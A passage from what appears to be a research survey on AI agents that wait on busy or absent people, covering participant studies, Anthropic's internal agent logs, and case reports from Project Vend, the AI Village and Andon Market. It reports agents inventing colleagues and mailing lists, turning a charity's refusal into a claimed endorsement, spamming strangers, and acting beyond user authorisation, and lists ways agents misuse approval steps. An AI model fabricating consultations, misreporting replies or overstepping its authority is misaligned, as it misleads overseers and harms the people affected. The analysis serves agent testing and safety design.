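An agent that used such predictions to decide when to ask received ratings 36.8% higher than the original agent. This is weak evidence that the predictions helped, because only 16 people tried the new agent, 12 of them had never used the original, and the researchers didn't assign people to the two agents at random.

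### Attentive people in short sessions

These experiments capture human judgement that a simulator would have to be told to imitate, such as an architect's dislike of a lobby. But the participants had agreed to give the agent their attention, unlike a finance officer with forty other requests, and most were paid for it. Participants in Collaborative Gym worked to make sure every task got finished, so success rates from experiments like these probably overstate how well the same agents would do with busy people.

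As in the comparisons with simulators, every participant was a user working alone with an agent on a task they controlled. Nobody played a colleague, so the agents never had to work out whom to ask or get an answer from someone with no interest in the task.

None of these studies made people late or absent to test the agent, or measured what people forgot. Workers in CollabSkill could withdraw early, and completed about 4.2 of the suggested five sessions each, but a withdrawal didn't leave an agent waiting for an answer. In Collaborative Gym, people could reply whenever they liked, but the results don't separate quick replies from slow ones. Shen and colleagues' calculations include an impatient user, which is the closest case to a person who leaves, but that user is simulated.

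An experimenter could combine real answers with controlled delays by holding each reply for a random time before passing it to the agent. Studying what people forget would still take weeks.

### How many people a comparison needs

The more people vary, the more sessions it takes to tell two agents apart. If different people use each agent, the number of sessions needed per agent is roughly

$$n = \frac{15.7\,s^2}{d^2}$$

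where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they vary, and *d* is the difference the experiment should be able to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

The table uses a standard deviation of about 18 points, which would produce roughly the instability that CollabSkill's resampling showed. The last column assumes that half of the variance (*s*²) comes from lasting differences between people, which cancel out when each person uses both agents.

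| Difference to detect | People needed if each uses one agent | People needed if each uses both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | About 100 | About 25 |
| 5 points | About 410 | About 100 |
| 2 points | About 2,540 | About 640 |

By this estimate, CollabSkill could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points between two agents, with about 77 sessions for each. The best and worst agents were 7.2 points apart, so that difference is probably real, but the 2-point difference between the top two could easily be due to chance.

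A study needs far fewer participants if each person uses both agents, but people learn from the first session, so half should start with one agent and half with the other. Collaborative Gym didn't balance the order this way in its turn-taking comparison.

Experiments that record only success or failure need many sessions. If one agent succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, a comparison needs about 385 sessions per agent. If the agents differ only in how they handle late replies, and replies are late in one session in five, it takes five times as many sessions to collect the same number of useful ones. Imposing a delay in every session would avoid the need for these extra sessions.

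## Logs and surveys from agents at work

An agent's activity log records how long it waited for people, who may be in meetings, busy with other tasks or at home. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published figures in October 2026 on how long agents waited for its own staff.

### Agents at Anthropic

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied how agents had changed work inside the company. According to Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, they used personnel records, agents' activity logs, calendars, Slack messages and hiring managers' notes, and interviewed 17 employees. By August, interactive agents, which individual employees start and direct, were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one.

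Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, adds that the agents were waiting for someone to give an instruction, confirm a result or set the next step.

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents can produce. They estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, assuming 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the unit of text that a model produces. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results for four groups of staff:

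| Department | Hours of reading per employee per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer reading for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the output. Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of it is presumably code and routine notes. But someone who reads only a tenth has to choose what to read, and could miss the line where the agent reports guessing a delivery date.

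Employees responded by doing more "meta-work", such as writing standing instructions for agents, building dashboards, and setting agents to review one another. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the share of working hours could be quite different because sessions vary in length and people also work outside them.

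Some of the demand for attention came from agents asking badly, which quicker replies wouldn't have fixed. One engineer compared the agents to children who report an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger with the same alarm. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) describes an employee whose name stayed on a months-old document about company merchandise. Agents kept asking that person for T-shirts and mugs long after the employee's responsibilities had changed.

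### What counts as waiting

The 80% figure is a share of elapsed time, so its meaning depends on which hours are counted. Suppose an engineer works with an agent from 16:00 to 18:00, answers every question immediately, and goes home. The agent then asks one more question, which the engineer answers at 9:00 the next day, and finishes an hour later. The session lasts 18 hours and the agent waits for 15 of them, or 83%, although the engineer never keeps it waiting during working hours. Excluding long gaps would reduce the waiting time to zero.

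Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that Wilmers and colleagues excluded any wait of more than 30 minutes when they counted agents' working hours. It's unclear whether the 80% figure uses the same cut-off. If it doesn't, nights, weekends and meetings could account for much of the waiting. Meetings take up 20% more of the median employee's time than a year earlier, partly because the company has grown.

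If the cut-off applies, the waits were short and the people were probably around, which would be a stronger sign of overload. But a count that drops only the long waits presumably includes the short ones, which would weaken the claim about agents' working hours. If 80% of the six agent hours were short waits, agents were active for only 1.2 hours per employee hour. The six-to-one ratio also assumes that employees work 40 hours a week. If they work 50, the ratio falls to 4.8 to one.

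*Precise Records, Unstable Meanings* (Bosch, 2026) audited 41,495 transcript files that one group of coding agents produced over twelve weeks. Of the 87 files that spanned more than eight hours, 46 fell below eight hours after Bosch removed the longest gap in each.

A log also may not show whether an agent is stuck or has finished. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. Blahunka counts an agent as idle from the end of its turn until the next message arrives, so the idle time includes both agents that have delivered everything and agents that need a password. An agent at Anthropic that was waiting for an instruction could likewise have been waiting for an answer to its question or for its next job.

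Agents also wait for things other than people. Blahunka's model was working for 26% of the night, even though another agent, rather than a person, approved the plans and merged the finished features. Tests, builds and checks on a simulated phone presumably took up much of the rest.

The 80% also comes from a single company with a financial interest in how its agents look. According to Bot Mutiny, Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the study had no outside audit and reads like the work of a company that wants to sell shares. A high idle share can make the agents look good, because "human attention is the bottleneck" implies that they are ready and people are holding them back. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the bottleneck framing "such a strange way to put it".

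*Working with AI* (2026), a later Anthropic study, draws on 66 interviews outside Anthropic, at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. This fits the idea that people and their routines now limit what agents achieve, but the companies are Anthropic's customers, and interviews are a poor way to measure waiting times.

### When waiting is a loss

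Hochstein points out that the Anthropic study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Unlike an idle employee, who still draws a salary, an idle agent uses almost no computing power. Code submissions per engineer at the company rose to about five times their December 2025 level while its agents spent most of their sessions waiting. Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that output jumped after adoption. They caution that more code isn't necessarily better code and that engineers weren't randomly assigned to use agents.

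An agent can spend most of its time waiting even when the person never stops working. If the agent works for ten minutes and the person then needs ten minutes to read the result and write the next instruction, the agent waits half the time, and more than half if the person takes longer.

| Agents per person | Rounds of work per hour | Time per round | Share of time agents wait for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
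| 1 | 3 | 20 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 20 minutes | 50% |
| 6 | 6 | 60 minutes | 83% |

With two agents, the person is already busy all the time. Adding four more doesn't increase output, and it makes each task take three times as long. The delay is harmless if nobody needs the results today, but expensive if an agent is trying to accept a supplier's quote before it expires. The waiting share is 83% whether or not the delay does any harm.

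To call a wait a loss, a company would have to measure several things that elapsed time leaves out:

- Whether the agent was stuck or had finished.
- Whether it still had independent work to do.
- Whether the person was at work and free to answer.
- What the person did instead, and how much that was worth.
- Whether the agent could have asked earlier.
- Whether the delay made anyone else late.

Suppose the agents spent 80 of 100 session hours waiting. If 45 of those hours were at night, 20 came after the agent had finished, and 10 fell during meetings the person couldn't leave, five remain. Those five hours were wasted only if someone needed the result sooner and the person had nothing more useful to do.

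Many organisations don't seem to need results from agents quickly. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, a survey published in December 2025, 66% of deployments could tolerate responses that took minutes or longer. That figure is about people waiting for agents, though, and someone who accepts a ten-minute wait may not accept one of several days.

### Why faster agents barely shorten a session

If agents really do wait for 80% of a session, making them faster has little effect on how long it takes. Let *w* be the share of the session spent waiting and *s* the factor by which the agent speeds up. The new length, as a fraction of the old one, is

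$$\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}} = w + \frac{1-w}{s}$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With *w* at 0.8, an agent that works twice as fast cuts the session to 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9 of its former length, a saving of 10%. For a ten-hour session:

| Change | Hours waiting | Hours working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Agent works twice as fast | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Agent works ten times as fast | 8 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
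| Replies take half as long | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent asks half as many questions | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The last row assumes that each question causes the same delay. If so, halving the number of questions saves four times as much time as doubling the agent's working speed, even if people answer no faster.

A faster model may save even less than the 10%, because tests and builds would still take just as long. If the model accounted for 26% of the two working hours, the same share as in Blahunka's night, doubling its speed would save about 16 minutes out of ten hours.

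However, the calculation assumes that people would take just as long to respond to a faster agent, when they might respond sooner. Someone who turns to other work during a ten-minute run and comes back an hour later might stay and answer immediately if the run took only one minute.

The waiting share is also a poor measure of how promptly people reply, because it rises when the agent works faster. An agent that works for two hours and waits for four has a waiting share of 67%. If a new model does the same work in one hour and people reply as quickly as before, the share rises to 80%.

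### How much depends on the person

A second set of logs shows what agents need people for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each to the person or the agent.

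People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In a typical session, the person and the agent went back and forth about four times, and each message from the person led to around ten actions by the agent.

People therefore contributed most to settling the goal. Gulati and colleagues found that clarifying the goal was worthwhile only near the start of a long task. If that holds for coding sessions, a slow reply does the most harm early, and an agent could safely leave many later questions until the person returns.

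The model also rated how much each person seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the person had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's. These comparisons adjust for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the person worked in software.

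Agents also took more actions per message for experts than for novices, 12 compared with five. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in the users' tasks, occupations and models. With those held constant, each step up the scale added 9% more actions. Experts are four steps above novices, so they got about 41% more actions per message, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

The expertise ratings come from the same transcripts as the outcomes, which could exaggerate the benefit of expertise. One sign of expertise was whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so a session that went badly for some other reason might make its user look less knowledgeable. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

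Despite these weaknesses, the result is consistent with CollabSkill, where the worker seemed to matter more than the choice of agent. A company that tests an agent with its most experienced staff will probably get worse results when it gives the same agent to beginners.

### Friction in ordinary conversations

Outside researchers can rarely study such logs, because the companies that run the models hold the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results without seeing individual conversations.

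*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 249,834 chats with Claude from April and May 2026. The sample leaves out Claude Code and Anthropic's other agents, so it shows how people instruct and correct an assistant but not how they deal with one that works alone for hours.

Most people started with vague, high-level goals. In 41% of conversations, the person asked for everything at once, which was the lowest score for breaking the work into parts. Conversations were longer when more was at stake, averaging 6.5 turns for tasks with no lasting consequences and 12.4 for contracts, major financial decisions and similar matters. An agent that treats the first message as a complete brief would therefore often work from an incomplete one, as some agents in HiL-Bench did.

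The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations. HAS-Bench uses the same scale of human involvement but tested this level only in coding and research, so it barely covers the most common way of working in these conversations.

Almost half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, often because both the person and the model had failed in some way. Some of it was useful because it led to a clearer request. People tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, or about 39% of all conversations. In another 11% of all conversations, there was friction but the person made no visible effort to fix it. An agent that relies on complaints to learn of its mistakes would miss those cases.

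A model assigned all of these labels, and the checks on its accuracy were limited. For each label, Shao and colleagues compared the model's judgements with their own on ten conversations from a public collection. Agreement was 56% at first, and they revised the model's instructions until it agreed with them on all ten. Because they used these same conversations to revise the instructions, the final agreement doesn't show how often the model was right about the other quarter of a million.

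### Why time saved is hard to measure

An employer can't work out how much time agents save from a waiting share or a success rate. METR had trouble measuring time savings in 2026 while studying software developers, because some of them now run several agents at once and can't say how long any one task took.

Suppose a developer starts three agents on three tasks at 10:00, moves between them, and finishes everything at noon. Each task would have taken two hours by hand, and each took two hours with an agent. A log of individual tasks would show no time saved, although the developer did six hours of work in two. Dividing the developer's two hours among the tasks would fix this, but the log doesn't record when the developer was reading one agent's output, answering another, or taking a break.

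Researchers can instead have a model read each transcript and estimate how long the work would have taken without an agent. METR tried this on coding sessions in 2026 and treated the estimates as an upper limit, partly because people give agents jobs they would otherwise have skipped. If one of the developer's three tasks was a dashboard that nobody would have built by hand, the agents replaced four hours of work rather than six and produced a dashboard of unknown value.

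The comparison of engineers at Anthropic avoids some of these problems because it counts output per month instead of timing tasks. But an engineer can raise that count by splitting the same work into more submissions. Dominguez recommends discounting the fivefold rise in submissions in particular.

### What would have happened otherwise

Workplace logs capture delays and habits that the simulated users and colleagues in earlier tests don't reproduce. People leave documents out of date for months, start more agents than they can attend to, and drop sessions without explaining why. These logs would also be a better source of reply times for a simulated clock than office email, because they record how long people take to answer an agent, and people may well answer a colleague sooner.

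A log can't show what would have happened if the person had replied sooner or the agent had asked a better question. Comparing sessions with quick and slow replies isn't enough to establish the effect of reply speed. People may answer quickly when a task is going well and lose interest when it isn't, and easy questions get faster answers than hard ones. Sessions with quick replies would then succeed more often even if reply speed made no difference.

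A company could learn more by experimenting with how its agents ask questions. It could pick half of its employees at random and have their agents combine questions into one message that says how long each question can wait. It would then compare the two groups' finishing times and results. Choosing sessions at random instead of employees would hide part of the benefit, because if half of someone's agents sent fewer messages, the other half would get faster replies too.

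## Case reports of agents that run projects through people

At Anthropic, employees directed the agents. In a few public trials, an agent instead ran a project for days or weeks and asked people to do the parts it couldn't. The organisations behind these trials wrote most of the accounts, which often mix what happened with the operator's explanation of it.

### A shop that depended on its staff

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic's report on the first phase, *Project Vend*, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs had already tested agents on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, but the real shop needed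 a person to fill its fridge.

Claudius could email Andon Labs to have someone restock or inspect the shop. Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical work but nothing for questions. Its staff also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so Claudius's main supplier knew about the experiment. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claudius asked for help, how long people took to respond, or how many requests went wrong.

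Claudius gave in to customers too easily. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave some items away. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

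### A colleague who did not exist

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons, to sign its contract. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

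Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote notes about a meeting with security that never took place, in which it learned that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. After that it returned to normal.

Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the episode. It notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack, but doesn't claim this was the cause. Whatever the cause, an agent that remembers arranging a delivery with Sarah has no reason to arrange it with anyone else. After being corrected, Claudius also turned against the only people who could restock the fridge.

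Other models invented colleagues too. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI companies and similar firms, run by six models. One agent, based on gpt-oss-20b, described a four-person pricing team when someone asked who kept prices fair. When asked for their names, it reasoned that it shouldn't make up real names, but then made up four and sent them. Andon Labs thinks that agents invent such things to please customers. That explanation fits the pricing team better than Sarah, because no customer had asked about her.

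### Thirty minutes without a reply

In another of Andon Labs' trials, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 acted as chief executive over two other agents. Customers wanted refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could pay, and the staff didn't respond for a while. After a little more than 30 minutes, the agent was calling the silence "permanent" and the situation an "apocalypse". It wrote many similar passages and created many useless notes and tasks.

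A typical email reply takes longer than that, so the agent treated a normal wait as a catastrophe. Even CoworkerBench might not have revealed this error, because its simulated colleagues usually answer sooner.

Andon Labs' explanation is that agents' language becomes more extreme as they read their own and each other's messages. If so, the danger comes more from leaving an agent running with nothing useful to do than from the delay. Pausing the agent until someone replies, as the better waiting tool in SentinelBench does, might prevent the problem, though Andon Labs doesn't report trying this.

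### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* report on the second phase (December 2025) describes a shop that lost money much less often than in the first. Claudius, the agent running the shop, used newer models and had a customer database, a reminder tool and a way to collect payment before placing an order. It also had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. As a result, customers got higher prices and longer waits, but its promises were more realistic.

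Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase. Elsewhere in Andon Labs' network, human review also stopped an email in which an agent asked MIT about licensing algorithms on behalf of a customer who was pretending to have a million dollars to spend.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that they used the same model and shared many blind spots, so Cash was a poor substitute for a human approver.

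Claudius also remained bad at judging who had authority. During a vote on a name for the new manager, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this and soon announced that an employee, Mihir, was the real chief executive, and the people running the trial had to step in. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tested the agent in their newsroom talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

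Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions at around the same time, and its employees were also getting tired of asking for discounts. The better results could have come from any of these. Anthropic suspects that the remaining problems come from training models to be helpful. That is plausible but untested, because nobody ran the shop with a model trained differently.

### Organising an event in a park

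The research project AI Digest runs the AI Village, where several agents pursue open-ended goals in public. Each agent has its own computer and email account, and visitors could join the agents' group chat. In May 2025, four agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people came to the event in a San Francisco park, while its *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) reports about 25.

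The agents spent most of the time searching unsuccessfully for a venue. Over 26 days, three of them sent a total of eight emails to venues. They were relying on a budget that OpenAI's o3 had made up, and one negotiation ended when they learned that the price was $7,500. A library in Oakland never answered, so the agents decided to phone it. None of them could make phone calls, although o3 insisted that it had a phone.

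After an email went unanswered, Claude Sonnet 3.7 asked AI Digest's staff to call the library. Ten minutes later a visitor to the chat offered to call instead, then pointed out that the library took bookings online. By day 20 the staff had told the agents to give up on venues and choose a park. People suggested both ideas that got the agents past the unanswered email.

The agents also wasted four days on a 93-person mailing list that o3 had invented. Sonnet took o3's message as an instruction and created an empty file with the list's name, and all four agents then tried to recover the missing contents. People repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. AI Digest suggests that the other agents accept o3's statements too readily and save them to memory as facts.

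At the event, Larissa Schiavo, a volunteer whom Sonnet had recruited on Twitter, read the story aloud, and AI Digest provided someone to film it. While Claude Opus 4 was trying to order pizza, three leftover pizzas arrived from a nearby running group. A test that checked only whether food arrived would have given the agent credit.

A year later, agents in the Village organised a second event, with newer models and more help. The main account, AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that AI Digest warns may contain errors. This time AI Digest assigned Schiavo, an experienced event organiser, to the agents from the start. Schiavo offered them two venues, signed the rental agreement, and did the shopping. The agents had a venue within hours, but that doesn't show they had become better at finding one.

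More than 70 people had signed up, and 15 came. During the show, the agents kept people waiting. Claude Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to answer its first cue because it was reorganising its memory. Kimi K2.6 went silent during two group performances, and Opus had to cover for it in the second.

### How a refusal became an endorsement

Agents that contact outsiders have to keep track of what those people said. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in 2025 when four Claude models in the Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false claims, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

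Some of the emails promoted a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, replied, and its refusal changed as the agents passed it on:

1. Two representatives of the charity separately turned down Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.
2. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that the charity had reviewed the tool.
3. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it.
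4. Claude Haiku 4.5 told other organisations that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally.

Opus's memory contained both the refusal it had received and Sonnet's claim of approval. Tekofsky calls this doublethink, and found no statement in the agents' reasoning that they meant to deceive anyone. The contradiction would at least have been easier to notice if the memory had kept the charity's exact words next to every claim about them.

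Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, and Tekofsky considers it probably the most honest agent in the Village. But in a later campaign, most of the Claude models wrote accurate emails at first and started making false claims only after five to ten emails, so seven are too few to show that Gemini would have stayed accurate.

### Unwanted thanks

In December 2025, AI Digest asked the agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), another summary written by a Claude model, describes hundreds of thank-you emails to software developers, teachers and others. By Christmas Day, Claude Haiku 4.5 had counted 157 acts, but the summary mentions one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business.

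In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) used the Village's logs to reconstruct how one of these emails was sent. Claude Opus 4.5 found the address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in data attached to his published code. The agent needed several sessions to type and send the message, then recorded the act as complete because the number of emails in its sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. The agents had a careful procedure for checking that an email had gone out, but it couldn't show whether the recipient was pleased.

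Pike was furious and said so publicly. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop." The developer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people isn't kindness, and asked them to confirm that they had discussed this with the whole Village. The agents stopped the campaign, and AI Digest banned unsolicited emails.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, told Willison that AI Digest should probably have done this during the earlier charity campaign. Binksmith also expected the emails to have wasted very little of people's time, but that is the operator's estimate, and the complaints suggest that lost time wasn't what bothered people most. Willison argues that a person should decide whether to contact a stranger at all.

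The day after Christmas, the agents asked Binksmith for permission to launch a website where people could request help. They finished building it while checking for a reply, and when none came, they wrote handover notes for the next session. It was sensible to keep working while they waited, but the summary doesn't mention a reminder, even though Binksmith had given the agents instructions earlier that day.

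### When the agent is the employer

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna received a $100,000 budget and hired staff through job ads and phone interviews. Some applicants got an offer after one call of 5 to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna didn't always tell them that it was an AI. Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

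NBC News reports that Andon Labs' staff opened Luna's bank and email accounts and still approve large purchases, although co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the company's businesses have no human decision-makers. According to NBC News, hiring someone to run the shop was one of the priorities in Luna's initial instructions, but the company's launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, says that Luna hired people because it "knew that she needed them".

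Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs' staff told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Sources disagree about what led up to the dismissal. The Next Web reports months of warnings and extra training. LobsterBlog, summarising Andon Labs' write-up, reports that Luna and an agent running a café in Stockholm excused 27 late arrivals without giving any warnings. It adds that Luna at first recommended only a formal warning, and changed its answer once a manager made clear that the aim was to dismiss the worker. In both versions a person started the process, so "AI fires worker" is misleading.

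The two agents also approved every request for time off, including seven at short notice that left the shop closed. A worker told Pirate Wires that the supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". Petersson thinks a human boss would probably have dismissed the late employee much sooner.

In June, two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised it. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent broken payment links and sometimes didn't reply. In this case the agent was the unreliable collaborator, and people had to wait for it.

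The AI agent running a café in Stockholm made a mistake it could have avoided by asking its staff first. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, the agent suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode.

### From incidents to tests

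Claudius invented Sarah once in about a month. If such episodes happen at random, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every three years to more than one a week. This range applies only to that model in that shop, and it assumes that Anthropic would have been just as likely to publish a report on the month if nothing strange had happened.

Selection is a bigger problem in the Village, which has grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. A write-up covers only a few memorable minutes of those 216 daily hours of agent activity, and would probably leave out an agent that politely reminded a supplier and got an answer.

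The incidents are still useful to testers because they suggest checks that few designers would have thought of, such as whether every colleague in an agent's notes exists. A benchmark could make that check in every run and compare each claim an agent makes about a reply with the reply itself. It could also leave a refund request unanswered for 45 minutes and see what the agent does. Repeating these situations with several models would give failure rates, which a month in one shop can't provide.

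## Safety when the person who must approve is late, absent or tired

The agent in Andon Labs' trial that expressed despair after half an hour of silence had no way to pay the refunds, so it produced only useless notes. An agent with access to the bank account could have paid them. Companies rely on human approval to prevent this, but approval protects them only if the agent stops when nobody answers and the person actually reads the request. The main benchmarks of unauthorised action test neither condition, because they give the agent either a person who always answers or nobody to ask, and count the forbidden actions.

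### How an agent can misuse an approval step

Suppose a finance officer must approve the payment for the packing machine. The agent can go wrong in five ways:

- Treating silence as consent. It asks on Monday and pays on Thursday because the officer hasn't objected.
- Guessing instead of asking. It picks a budget to charge because finding out would take a day.
- Reporting a consultation that didn't happen. It tells the manager that finance has agreed, although it never contacted finance.
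- Pressing or misleading people to get a reply. It says the quote expires tonight when it is valid for another week, or sends a reminder every ten minutes.
- Flooding people with requests. It asks the officer to approve forty trivial steps, and the officer approves the payment along with them.

Evaluators can't always detect a false consultation from the message log. The agent that renamed another user's account to match the person it needed would have left a log that appeared to show it contacting the right person.

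According to *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), an agent may act on an unclear request only if every assumption behind the action meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it is true, the user has settled it or authorised the action anyway, or the agent has told the user about it while the action can still be undone. If a user asks to cancel a reservation and there are two, the agent can ask which one. It can also guess, cancelling one and telling the user about the other, provided it can restore the cancelled booking.

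The last condition is weak when the user is away. If the manager is out until Monday and free cancellation ends on Saturday, a message on Friday gives the manager no real chance to object.

### An expired question is not approval

If an approval request expires or the channel closes, the agent has no more authority than it had before asking. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) applies this rule to harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. While the harness is running, nothing may answer an approval request automatically. Four of the five harnesses tested wait for an answer without a time limit. This can stall the work, so a harness could also send a single reminder.

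A harness could instead refuse the request after a time limit. That is safer than paying, but the harness is still answering for the person, and an agent that mistakes this for finance's decision might tell the supplier the deal is off. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore requires that when someone stops the agent while a request is open, the harness withdraws the request, tells the model that nobody refused, and rejects any later answer.

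A reply isn't always a valid approval. According to *BizAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, approval must cover the actual operation and its terms, come from someone with the authority to give it, and arrive before the agent acts. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a stricter system in which each confirmation allows the agent to perform only the confirmed action, unchanged and only once.

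A test of these rules could repeat the same payment request and vary what happens next:

| After the request | What the agent should do | What the log shows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The officer approves | Pay once | No payment, or two |
| The officer refuses | Not pay | A payment after the refusal |
| Nobody replies | Remind the officer and report that the request is still open | A payment, or a claim that finance agreed |
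| Approval arrives after the request has expired | Ask again | A payment based on the old request |
| The supplier raises the price after approval | Ask about the new price | A payment at the higher price |

The first row matters because an agent that never paid anything would pass all the others. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) checked both whether approved actions were completed and whether rejected ones were blocked. Seven of 300 approved actions remained unfinished, and four public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, carried out a protected action after a person had rejected it. A more cautious model might not prevent rejected actions from going ahead if the fault is in the surrounding workflow.

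Waiting can also do harm. In one BizAgentBench case, the window for a priority booking closes before the warehouse confirms, so an agent that waits for confirmation cannot meet the first delivery deadline. A tester should therefore record missed deadlines and unauthorised actions separately.

### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. In one, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum. The test environment does not block such actions, so the tasks measure whether the agent refrains from them.

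The researchers ran four models on every task, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something the user hadn't authorised. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents acted without authorisation more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so a test that includes only malicious instructions would miss much of the problem.

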